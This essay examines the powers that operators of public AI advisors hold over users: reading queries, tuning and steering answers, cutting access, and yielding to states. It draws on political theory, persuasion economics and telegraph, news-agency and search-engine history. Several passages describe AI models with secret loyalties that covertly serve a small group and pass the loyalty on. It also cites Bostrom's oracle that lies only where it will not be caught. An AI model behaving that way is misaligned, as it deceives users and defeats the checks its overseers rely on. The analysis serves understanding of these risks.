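# Operator control over a hosted AI advisor open to the whole public

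## What a hosted AI advisor is and what its operator controls

A hosted AI advisor is an AI question-answering service that people reach over a network, usually from a phone or browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are two of the largest. The operator is the company or public body that runs the servers. Anyone may use such a service, often for free, but every answer depends on the operator's servers.

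### Weights, hosting and local copies

The service runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. What it learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer's training process adjusts little by little until the continuations are good. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and picks a likely next word, then repeats the process for each word after that. The weights are an ordinary computer file that can be copied. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, and nobody can switch that copy off remotely.

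OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and send out only the answers, while other developers publish their weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. A local model is one that runs on hardware that the user or their organisation controls. An open-weight model is not always local, though people often treat the two terms as the same. If it runs behind somebody else's website, it is still a hosted advisor, and that website's operator can read what users send.

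Running a model locally requires enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces this to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, though it can change the model's answers.

### One question, from phone to answer

Suppose an adult in the United States with a free ChatGPT account writes that a mole on their back has changed shape since the summer and asks whether to worry. The stages below are common to hosted advisors, but the details about personal data come mostly from the 10 September version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). A privacy policy is good evidence of what an operator reserves the right to do, but it doesn't show how often the operator does it, and a user cannot check that from a phone.

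The question is linked to the user's account, for which OpenAI holds a name, contact details and date of birth. The phone also sends its Internet Protocol (IP) address, device type and the time. OpenAI uses the IP address to work out the user's general area, partly for security and partly to make responses more accurate. It may also estimate the user's age. The operator's software can use this information to allow, restrict or refuse the request. The user can see whether the service opens, but little of what the software inferred about them.

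Who else can see the conversation about the mole depends on the type of account. If the user signed in through an employer's business account, its administrators can read the conversation. If a teenager has linked accounts with a parent, OpenAI may alert the parent when it detects a serious safety concern.

OpenAI describes all ChatGPT conversations as encrypted both in transit and in storage, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Encryption of this kind keeps out an eavesdropper on the network. It does not keep out the operator, whose machines have to decrypt the question before the model can process it. (Some newer systems try to close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory the machine's own administrator cannot read, and with attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of which software it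 is running.)

Next the operator's software picks a model. Operators run several because the large ones cost more per answer. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.5 Instant by default in June 2026, and that OpenAI said it did about as well on health questions as the company's most capable models. That would be good news for the person with the mole, although the tests were OpenAI's own. Google, by contrast, removed the Flash and Pro models from free Gemini accounts on 9 October that year, leaving only Flash-Lite, and its help pages gave no reason, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Four days later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to consumers on paid plans.

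An operator may display a model's name, but the name does not prove that this model wrote the answer or that the operator is running it without quantization. Software developers have the same difficulty with an endpoint, a network address where a provider claims to serve a named model.

Before the question reaches the model, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the user normally does not see. The instructions might set the tone, give the date, or tell the model to urge a doctor's visit whenever a user describes a symptom that could be cancer. They could just as easily tell it to mention one particular telehealth company. An operator can edit one line and, within minutes, change the answers every user receives.

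The software may then add stored memory, including facts from earlier chats and, for some users, health data. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The model could now receive a dermatologist's note from 2023 along with the question about the mole, which might well improve the answer. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has promised not to use connected records or conversations about them to train its foundation models or target advertising. The user can delete individual memories in the settings, but it is harder to tell which ones the software gave the model for this question.

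Now the model runs. The whole arrangement fits in one expression. The answer *a* is a draw from

P<sub>w</sub>(*a* | *s*, *m*, *q*)

which is the probability that a model with weights *w* gives to the answer *a*, given the system prompt *s*, the memory *m* and the question *q*. The user writes *q* and has some say over *m*. The operator sets *w* and *s*, and its software decides which parts of *m* go in. It can also replace *w* with new weights at any hour. The word "draw" matters too. The software usually picks at random among likely next words, so the same question asked twice can bring two different answers with nobody having touched anything. For that reason one person comparing two answers can hardly ever tell a deliberate change from chance.

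Most operators also run filters, separate programs that check the question, the draft answer or both against the operator's rules. A filter can block an answer, cut it short or replace it with a standard message. The person with the mole might see a refusal but would not know whether it came from the filter, the system prompt or the model's training. OpenAI lists monitoring any content on its platforms as one of the ways it prevents fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

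Finally, the exchange goes into the query log, the operator's stored record of what users asked and what the advisor answered. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once but may remain on the servers. OpenAI undertakes to remove it from its systems within 30 days, and the same limit applies to Temporary Chats, which are deleted automatically. OpenAI may keep data longer for security reasons, after a ban for breaking its usage policies, or under a legal duty such as a subpoena. It also keeps text from which it has already removed identifying details for use in training, with the user's permission.

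A question typed into a pharmacy's or an insurer's app takes a somewhat different route. The app may use the same model through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a hosted model. The app's owner can then write its own instructions and keep its own records. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not cover content it handles for these business customers. That content is covered by separate agreements, which the person asking has probably never read.

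### Five powers

The operator's powers follow from this path, and there are five worth keeping apart.

The operator can see queries, and it can use the account, the memory and the log together to learn who asked, roughly from where, and what they were afraid of.

The operator can tune the advisor's answers through the choice of model, the weights, the system prompt and the filters. Tuning is unavoidable because somebody has to decide, for example, how readily the advisor tells people with moles to see a doctor. It is also mostly welcome, because an untuned model would be a poor advisor.

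The operator can limit or end access for one account, for a country, or for everyone who does not pay. It can also retire a model that people have come to rely on. Portability is a user's ability to move chats, memories and settings from one operator to another. OpenAI lists a right to transfer personal data among several that users may have "depending on where you live".

The operator can steer users by shaping answers to move their beliefs or choices toward an end they did not ask for. Steering needs only the tools already used for tuning and differs from it in purpose. An instruction to recommend prompt medical attention serves the person asking, while an instruction to recommend the clinic that pays the operator serves someone else, though the two answers could read almost alike. Seeing users' queries also helps the operator steer, because it can remember a user's fears and fit the message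 to them.

The operator can also pass any of these powers to a state that demands them. The terms on which a state can read conversations are partly public. OpenAI's (2025) law enforcement policy requires US authorities to provide a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent to get user information other than content. It requires a valid warrant or equivalent for the content of chats, except in emergencies. The privacy policy also allows OpenAI to share personal data with authorities, within the law, if it finds "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Both documents concern disclosure, but it would also be technically possible for a government to have an operator change a system prompt or shut out a region, and the government would have only one company to approach.

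### How many people, and who governs the operators

The number of people using advisors subject to these controls has grown quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and that OpenAI later announced it had passed one billion active users. By 29 September it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Both totals are the companies' own counts, and they are not directly comparable because a monthly figure includes people who open an app only once a month, while a weekly figure may miss them.

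In July, OpenAI said more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to IT之家. That would be around a quarter of its users.

Use is also concentrated, though operators' shares change. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, users move between operators, but two operators still handle about four in five of these prompts.

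Company law determines who decides how an operator uses its powers. Anthropic, the American company behind the advisor Claude, is an unusually well documented example because it published its share structure on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell stock to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described five classes of stock. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. It earns no money, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has four trustees and one vacant seat, and lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. Class N, whose holders include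 Amazon and Google, has no vote except where the law requires one.

The public could buy Class A shares, and Anthropic (2026) had sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, when the offering closed on 20 November. The company warned in its filing that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The trust looks like the main check on the founders, but it may be a weaker one than its right to pick directors suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

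Founder control of this sort is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Using Claude gives a person no vote in Anthropic's arrangement, and a user who bought a Class A share would still have next to no influence on how Claude answers.

### The claim that equal access spreads power

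On a hopeful view, people who cannot afford a specialist or a lawyer now get advice that may come close to what the rich pay for, and if everyone has the same advisor, old advantages should shrink. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a version of this argument, in which consumers will get smarter and smarter models if competition stays strong, and that could even out differences in capability between people.

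80,000 Hours offers this as one way its main worry might turn out wrong. The worry is that the few who control the best AI will end up making all the important decisions. The essay illustrates the worry with an invented scenario, which isn't evidence that this will happen. Two AI companies want to merge, and citizens of the 2030s ask their personal AI advisors whether that is a good idea. Most of those advisors run on models from the same two companies, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. The hopeful argument may well be right about how users compare with one another, but the worry is about the operator's power over all of them. An advisor that is equally good for everyone still leaves the operator with all five powers over each user.

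The claim to test is that giving everyone the same advisor spreads power. The premise that everyone gets the same advisor is only partly true today. Google keeps its better models for paying users, and it first released Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest model, to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. But the claim is most interesting if we assume that the advisor is the same for everyone.

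Theory can work out what follows when one party controls everybody's advice, but not whether any operator behaves that way. Telegraph companies, news agencies and search engines once held comparable positions, and there are records of how their owners used them. Experiments can measure how far an advisor shifts people's beliefs. Evidence about how today's operators behave comes from court files, company reports, laws, government orders and known cases of withdrawn access, and from tests in which outsiders probe an endpoint to find out which model and instructions are behind it. Whether users can get away from an operator depends on how capable open-weight models are, what the hardware costs, how well private hosting works and how much real competition there is. The answer may differ from one of the operator's powers to another. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no query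 log with any operator and can't be cut off by one, but the developer's training still shapes every answer they get.

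## The theoretical case that equal access leaves power with the operator

### An oracle and whoever runs it

In *Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AIs that only answer questions, which he called oracles, with AIs that carry out commands or pursue broad goals on their own. An oracle looks like the safest kind because its makers can confine it and let out only text. Bostrom warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be a source of "immense power" for its operator, who might be corrupt or unwise. He also thought it could matter a great deal who chooses the questions, puts them in order and passes on the answers.

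Bostrom had in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and he stressed the danger that its operator would gain a decisive lead over everyone else. When the public can use the AI too, the operator is no longer the only one with answers, unless it keeps a better model for itself. But everyone else still gets their answers through the operator.

More recent work describes secret loyalties, which could let an operator's influence outlast its control of the servers. An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to behave as intended while covertly serving one person or a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) and 80,000 Hours' essay on power concentration discuss the idea mainly out of concern about AI in armies and governments. But a developer could also train such a loyalty into an advisor's weights, and it would then be present in every downloaded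 copy.

Outsiders might find a secret loyalty very hard to detect if the developer's AI were far ahead of their own, and disloyal models could pass the loyalty on to later models. This argument is about what somebody could build, and 80,000 Hours gives no example of a public advisor with one.

### A power that nobody uses

Even if an operator never does any of this, the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that its users have lost some freedom. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sets out Pettit's account before attacking it. On this account, a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power to interfere in it that the person does not control. Pettit calls such uncontrolled power domination. The standard example is a slave who can do as he likes only because his kindly master allows it. Pettit also imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door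 open but could shut any of them at will. Neither his good intentions nor the likelihood of his shutting a door makes a difference, because he could change his mind, so only an external check on his power would reduce the domination.

For Pettit, a restriction is domination only if the person restricted does not control it. If I give a friend the key to my drinks cabinet and ask her to return it only on 24 hours' notice, she restricts me on my own terms. Similarly, a user who tells an advisor never to discuss betting sites remains free in Pettit's sense. An operator that imposes the same ban on its own authority interferes with that user's freedom.

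Withdrawing access fits this account easily, since the operator controls who can use the advisor. Steering users fits less neatly because it leaves their options open. It fits only if misdescribing an option counts as interfering with someone's choice to take it, which seems reasonable. A company's promise not to steer is then only a statement of its own good intentions, while a law that a court will enforce is an outside check.

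The obvious reply is that an unused power harms nobody. If the person with the changing mole got sound advice, it seems odd to say they were unfree while they read it. One partial answer is that people adjust to a power before anyone uses it. A slave has reason to keep his master happy, and a user who knows that strangers could read a question may leave out the embarrassing detail that matters most. A new owner, a new board or a government order can also put a harmless power in the hands of someone with other plans. These are good reasons to worry about real operators, but they rest on harm that is actual or at least likely. The reply still seems to me to hold for a power that affects nobody and that nobody will ever use.

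Simpson raises a more general objection. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could alone. If goodwill never counts as a check, the slave is still dominated. But everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, including kings and generals, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. An operator's power over its users would then be one more instance of the domination that exists among all people.

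I don't think this makes the operator's power equal to the crowd's. Simpson discusses a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, in which we suppose that one party wants to interfere, hold everyone else's wishes fixed, and see whether that party succeeds. Simpson argues that the test can't rescue Pettit's theory, but it does identify a real difference. An operator that decides to close an account succeeds whatever anybody outside the company wants. Ten rival operators could shut the same person out of hosted advice altogether only by acting together. Staff can also check an operator to some extent by refusing to go along. 80,000 Hours expects that check to weaken as AI does more of the work, because a small group would no longer have to persuade a large workforce that its plans are acceptable.

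### Steering users who know the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved that steering can work even on people who know it is happening. In its example, a prosecutor sways a judge by choosing which investigation to run, although the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The example works with the same numbers for an advisor.

Say a telehealth subscription suits 30% of users, and the operator can tell which ones but the users cannot. A buyer gains 1 if the subscription suits them and loses 1 if it doesn't, so a sensible user buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. Without advice, nobody buys. If the operator advises honestly, the 30% it suits buy, and the average gain across all users is 0.3.

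Now suppose the operator earns a commission on every sale. It adopts a rule, and users know what the rule is. The advisor recommends the subscription to everyone it suits and to 3/7 of everyone else. Out of 100 users, the 30 it suits get a recommendation, and so do 30 of the other 70. For someone who gets one,

P(suits | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough to make buying reasonable. So 60 people buy, twice as many as under honest advice. Thirty of them gain 1 and thirty lose 1, and users as a group end up exactly where they would have been with no advisor at all. The operator has kept the whole value of the information for itself, without telling anyone anything the rule did not allow for.

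The operator can sell to at most 60% of users like these. A rational person's beliefs after the advice must average out to the belief they started with, which here is 0.3. The operator reaches the 60% limit by bringing each buyer to exactly 50% and everyone else to zero, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if a share *p* of users is suited and they need a probability *t* before they buy, with *p* below *t*, the operator can sell to at most *p*/*t* of them. Caution helps users by raising *t*. If a bad purchase costs three times what a good one gains, *t* rises to 0.75 and maximum sales fall to 40%.

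The same formula shows how reading users' questions helps an operator steer them. Suppose half the users are cautious in this way and half are not. With one rule for everybody, the operator can sell to at most 40% of them. If it can tell from the query log who is cautious, it can give each group its own rule and sell to 50%.

### When the assumptions fail

All this assumes that the operator is bound by its rule and that users know the rule and update their beliefs correctly. Changing one assumption at a time in the subscription example gives quite different results.

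| Situation | Unsuited users who get a recommendation | Users who buy | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | none | 30% | +0.30 |
| Known, binding rule | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| No binding rule, and users know it | all | none | 0 |
| Users wrongly think the advice is honest | all | 100% | −0.40 |
| Users give the 30% only half its proper weight | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |

If nothing binds the operator, it will recommend the subscription to everyone. Users who realise this learn nothing from a recommendation and don't buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that, with a rational receiver, a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can.

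Whether a real operator is committed is debatable. Releasing a model with fixed weights could count as a commitment, but the operator can still rewrite the system prompt in minutes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the intermediate case, where the announced rule holds only some of the time and the receiver can't tell when. In our example, if the operator breaks its rule for a random fifth of users and recommends the subscription to everyone in that fifth, it can still sell to 60% of users by recommending it to only 2/7 of the unsuited users among the rest. Sales collapse only when the rule covers fewer than 4/7 of users, so the operator's promise can be fairly unreliable and still work.

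The fourth row of the table is the worst for users, and it may be closest to ordinary life, because people normally don't see the system prompt. The 60% ceiling protects only those who know the rule or guess it correctly.

Many people also neglect base rates, which here means giving too little weight to the fact that the subscription suits only 30% of users. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models this by raising the prior odds to a power α, where a value below 1 means neglect. (The last row of the table uses α = 0.5.) A sender does strictly better persuading such a person in two steps than in one, because the unfavourable starting odds count for a little less after each step. If the person overweights the base rate, two steps leave the sender worse off. The effect of neglect is worrying for an AI advisor because a chat has many steps.

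Laboratory evidence gives the basic result some support. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a lone sender used a noisy signal, much as the theory predicts, and that receivers followed the suggestions. The 30% and 50% figures, however, are invented. A proof can establish that an operator could steer even well-informed users, and under what conditions, but we need experiments to measure how far real advisors move real people and records to learn how often operators try.

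### Rivals and the threat of leaving

Competition may limit the operator's power because users can go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit, and the threat of it can discipline a company even if no customer ever complains. Rivals can also bring out information. In the subscription example, buyers think they have exactly a 50% chance of benefiting, so a competitor that profits when people keep their money needs to raise only a slight doubt to stop them. The first operator then does best by telling the truth from the start, because nobody can talk the 30% who really benefit out of buying.

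Theory partly supports the idea that competition brings out more information. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that it tends to do so when every sender can choose any signal it likes, including one tied to what the others reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that without that freedom the effect is ambiguous and depends on which signals each sender has available. A rival is little help if it can't supply what the first operator left out. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that more senders can even leave the receiver worse off when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, because each sender discloses less when others disclose more.

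The number of operators also matters. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar senders compete for one receiver's custom, and each discloses more as their number grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many senders. The US market, where two operators seem to handle most prompts, is far from that limit, though two may still be much better than one. When Wu and Ye added a second sender, who spoke publicly after the first, the two together revealed more than the lone sender had.

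Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, applied this line of work directly to AI advisors. They assume that no operator wants quite what the user wants, but that some weighted mix of the operators' interests comes close to it:

*u* ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>k</sub> + *c*

Here *u* is the user's benefit from a decision, each *U* is one operator's benefit from the same decision, the weights *w* are zero or more, and *c* is a constant. One example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI promotes the patient's recovery but is biased toward one manufacturer's drugs. If every relevant manufacturer has an AI in the market, the biases cancel out in the average. Under this condition, whenever a perfectly loyal advisor could lead the user to the best decision, competing disloyal advisors will also do so in every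 equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no operator gains by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. A related guarantee covers a user who tries all the advisors and then settles on the best one.

Collina and colleagues also checked whether such mixes exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and then under 100 rewordings of it, and the best blend of rewordings matched the original better than any single one did. This isn't very surprising, since rewordings of a prompt are likely to scatter around it. In a tougher test, they compared people's survey answers with those of various language models, and again a blend of models matched individual people better than any one model did. Neither test measured what operators earn from an answer, though, and the theorem about consulting all the advisors at once assumes that the user knows how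 each of them will respond, which most people don't know about even one advisor.

Being able to leave doesn't protect users from steering they can't notice. To guard against a deceptive oracle, Bostrom suggested checking a random sample of its answers. He saw that this fails for questions nobody can check, because the oracle could tell the truth only where it expects a lie to be caught. An operator could likewise slant only the advice that users can't check. A user soon discovers that a recommended restaurant has closed, but may never learn that an advisor's view of a company merger was slanted. Bostrom also suggested asking several oracles that can't communicate and trusting the answers they agree on, since there are many ways to deviate from the truth and they would have trouble settling on the same one. Users can try this today by putting the same question to rival operators' advisors.

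Users also lose something by switching. Suppose an honest rival offers the subscription user an average gain of 0.3, but switching loses them 0.1 in memories and time. The present operator can keep that user by leaving them a gain of 0.2, which lets it recommend the subscription to one in seven of the people it doesn't suit. If switching loses the user 0.3, the operator can go back to the full 3/7, as if the rival did not exist. Better portability would reduce this loss. Alex Komoroske, a software entrepreneur, argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that a few companies may inevitably run the models, and that the danger lies in letting them store everyone's memories as well. Pettit made a similar point about factories in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, saying that Thomas Jefferson did not want industry in America because workers under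 an overbearing employer would have had hardly anywhere else to go.

Competition between operators helps users least when the operators all want the same thing. If every operator earns a commission on the subscription, no mix of their interests comes close to the user's, and adding another operator with the same commission would not help. In the merger scenario from 80,000 Hours, consulting both companies' advisors would not help citizens, because both companies wanted the merger. Under Bostrom's comparison test, the advisors' agreement would then count as evidence that their advice was true. The same would happen if a government gave every operator in the country the same order.

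## What earlier information networks show: telegraph, news agencies and search

The records of the telegraph company Western Union, the news agencies and Google over-represent abuses that people discovered, so they are a poor guide to how common abuse was. They are more useful for learning how people discovered it and what, if anything, stopped it.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

Western Union bought its two main rivals in 1866 and dominated the American telegraph. A customer wrote a message on a paper form, a telegrapher sent it in Morse code, and another telegrapher wrote it out at the other end, so staff at both offices could read it. Offices also kept copies. *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) reports that a Pennsylvania law of 1855 required companies to keep them for three years, which gave the companies a record much like a query log.

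In May 1861, at the start of the Civil War, US marshals seized a year's worth of telegrams from telegraph offices in major cities, including more than 255,000 in Chicago alone. Reading so many by hand was slow, and the government seems to have learned little from them.

The most famous case is the US presidential election of November 1876. The Democrat Samuel Tilden won the popular vote, but both parties claimed electors in four states, and the Republican Rutherford Hayes became president. Lasar (2011) says that Western Union secretly passed leading Democrats' telegrams to the general agent of the Associated Press (AP), an association of newspapers that gathered news jointly, and that the agent relayed them to Hayes's camp. Lasar cites no letter or testimony for this. He also misnames the agent as Henry Nash Smith; the agent was William Henry Smith, a friend of Hayes. The story may still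 be true, and Western Union had reason to favour the Republicans, who had subsidised railways and telegraphs lavishly.

A short account by History News Network, which credits Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, describes a different leak, in which Western Union gave the *New York Times* a telegram showing that the Democrats were not yet sure they had won. According to Lasar, the newspaper needed no leak, because prominent Democrats had contacted it themselves to ask for the latest results.

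Historians have much firmer evidence that Western Union tried to keep telegrams from Congress. In December 1876 a House committee with a Democratic chairman demanded Republican telegrams about Louisiana, and a Senate committee with a Republican chairman demanded telegrams about Oregon, where Democrats had allegedly paid for an elector. William Orton, the company's president, protested that Congress was ordering his staff to become "spies and detectives" against their own customers. The House committee voted to hold him in contempt, and the Speaker threatened the company's executive committee with prison. On 19 January the company agreed to hand over about 3,000 telegrams.

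In October 1878 the *New York Tribune*, a Republican newspaper, deciphered and published coded Democratic telegrams. *The 19th-Century Election That Predicted the Mueller Mess*, in The American Conservative, says the telegrams described offers of $50,000 in Florida and $100,000 in South Carolina. The *Tribune* never named its source, but people widely assumed that the telegrams came from the batch Congress had obtained. Lasar, citing the historian Paul Starr, adds that Democrats never got to review the telegrams held by the Senate, and that nearly all of these were later destroyed, except some that discredited Tilden. If that is right, the most damaging leak came from politicians to whom the company had handed over the messages under threat.

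It came too late to affect the result. The code itself may have mattered more. Clark (1990), in *The Fox Goes To France*, found that confusion over the code stopped Tilden's men from buying a Florida official's vote that might have made Tilden president.

There is clearer evidence that Western Union used its power to refuse service. It gave the Associated Press (AP) exclusive access to its wires, and AP promised never to support a competing telegraph company. Newspapers that took AP's reports could not take any others, and they risked losing AP's reports if they criticised it. When the economist Henry George tried to start a newspaper in San Francisco, AP refused to supply him. He then set up his own news service in Philadelphia, and Western Union cut him off from the only telegraph line to the West.

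A Senate investigation described the arrangement in 1874, but it continued. Western Union's president told a House hearing that "the mere fact of monopoly proves nothing" and that what counted was whether the people in charge ran the company properly. Pettit's theory of freedom rejects this argument, which is the kindly master's defence. In 1881 the speculator Jay Gould bought control of Western Union. Many people believed he read his competitors' telegrams, but nobody could prove it.

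### Cables in wartime

States could also use networks they did not own. In August 1914, within a day of declaring war, Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. Germany then had to rely on radio, which anyone could intercept, and on the goodwill of neutral countries. The United States agreed to let Germany send diplomatic messages over American lines.

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this favour to propose an alliance to Mexico, offering it money and parts of US territory if it joined the war on Germany's side. The American line from Europe ran through Britain, where codebreakers read the telegram. The German embassy in Washington forwarded it to Mexico City by Western Union. The British obtained a second copy in Mexico, which let them show the telegram to President Wilson in February without admitting that they were reading his diplomats' traffic.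 The United States entered the war in April.

Britain openly cut off Germany's access and secretly read its messages. Cutting off access made the secret reading more useful because it pushed German messages onto lines Britain could tap. No law or court limited either power. Germany might have escaped both by using a route that didn't pass through anyone else's territory, but it had no secure one left.

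### The news agencies

By the time of the American election, three European agencies had divided much of the world's news between them. Under an agreement of 1870, Reuters of London took the British Empire and much of Asia, Havas of Paris took the French empire and southern Europe, and Wolff of Berlin took Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. *The Information Process* (Desmond, 1978) calls this the "Ring Combination". Each agency collected news in its own territory, exchanged it with the others, and had the exclusive right to sell the combined service there. A Madrid newspaper could therefore get reports from Berlin, but they came through Havas, which chose what to pass on.

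This was tuning on a very large scale, and at least one agency shared control of it with a state. In a secret agreement of 1869, the Prussian government gave Wolff money and priority on the state telegraph in return for a say over political dispatches. The territorial deal was less secret, and the people who minded it most worked in the news business. Kent Cooper, AP's general manager, complained that Reuters portrayed America to the world as a place of lynchings and strange crimes. The cartel weakened after the First World War as the American agency United Press, which had stayed outside it, sold news in its territories. AP and Reuters gave up the exclusive territories in 1934.

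At home, meanwhile, AP's by-laws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and let them obstruct membership applications from local rivals. The Supreme Court of Illinois had ruled in 1900 that a member's outright veto restrained trade. AP responded by re-forming in New York, where a member's "protest" could keep a rival out unless four-fifths of all members voted to overrule it. In 1942, while the Justice Department was investigating complaints, AP lowered the required vote to a simple majority but added an entry fee of 10% of everything the applicant's local competitors had paid AP since 1900. The fee for a new morning paper in New York came to $1,432,142.73.

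The U.S. Supreme Court struck these rules down in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). AP argued that newspapers could get news elsewhere and that the government was interfering with a free press. Justice Hugo Black replied that handicapping rivals was enough to break the law, even without a complete monopoly, and that "freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some." The government won without a full trial because the restrictions were in AP's printed by-laws, so nobody had to prove what members had said in private. A case against an AI operator could require proof of what a private system prompt said months earlier.

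### Search

Search engines come closer to an advisor because they respond to questions. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under EU competition rules for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google placed that service at or near the top of its results and demoted competing ones, so that the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average on the fourth page. This fits the definition of steering well, because people searching for a product had not asked for results that favoured Google's business. Experiments also suggest that the order of search results alone can change people's opinions.

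The Commission was able to check competitors' complaints itself by analysing results from about 1.7 billion searches. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, seven years after the fine and almost fourteen after the investigation began.

A month before that judgment, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully kept a monopoly in general search. His case was about how Google kept users away from competitors. By 2021 Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year to be the default search engine on people's devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief was written to argue one side, but it takes these facts from the trial court's findings. People can change the default setting, but they rarely do, and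 many don't know it exists. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be able to make another search engine the default while still sharing Google's revenue, and Google refused.

Mehta also found that Google's query data helped to protect its position. A search engine uses what people type and click on to improve its results, and better results bring in more users. With about half the market closed to them, competitors couldn't collect enough data to catch up. Google says it won "fair and square" and that Apple chose the product its customers liked best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Both could be partly true, since Google may have earned its lead with a better product and then gained much of its later advantage from deals that kept competitors small.

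In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). His final judgment of 5 December bans exclusive deals and requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results (syndication). AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can also benefit. The order lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

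Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling thrown out. The government wants a ban on payments for default placement, which Mehta rejected because it might hurt Google's partners. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

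### What the remedies achieved

The oldest remedy is the common carrier's duty to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Courts and state laws applied parts of this duty to telegraphs for decades before federal law did. *Inviolability of Telegraphic Communications* describes an Indiana ruling that a company could not refuse a message even if it served an immoral purpose. In 1910, some forty years too late to help Henry George, the Mann-Elkins Act made interstate telegraph and telephone companies common carriers under federal law, with a duty to charge reasonable rates and not to discriminate unjustly.

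*Telegraphs for the 1 Percent, Telephones for the People*, by the historian Richard John, contrasts the lightly regulated telegraph, which served a small elite, with the highly regulated telephone, which reached ordinary Americans. Regulation may have helped widen access, though a telephone was also much easier to use at home.

Common-carrier status did not stop companies from helping the government listen to calls. New York's police had been tapping telephones since 1895 with the telephone company's full cooperation. According to Jepsen, the public learned of it only in 1916, six years after the Mann-Elkins Act, when a Catholic officer felt guilty about listening to a priest and told a state committee. Congress banned unauthorised interception in 1934, but by 1940 the FBI was tapping telephones again, on the theory that it could listen as long as it did not divulge what it heard.

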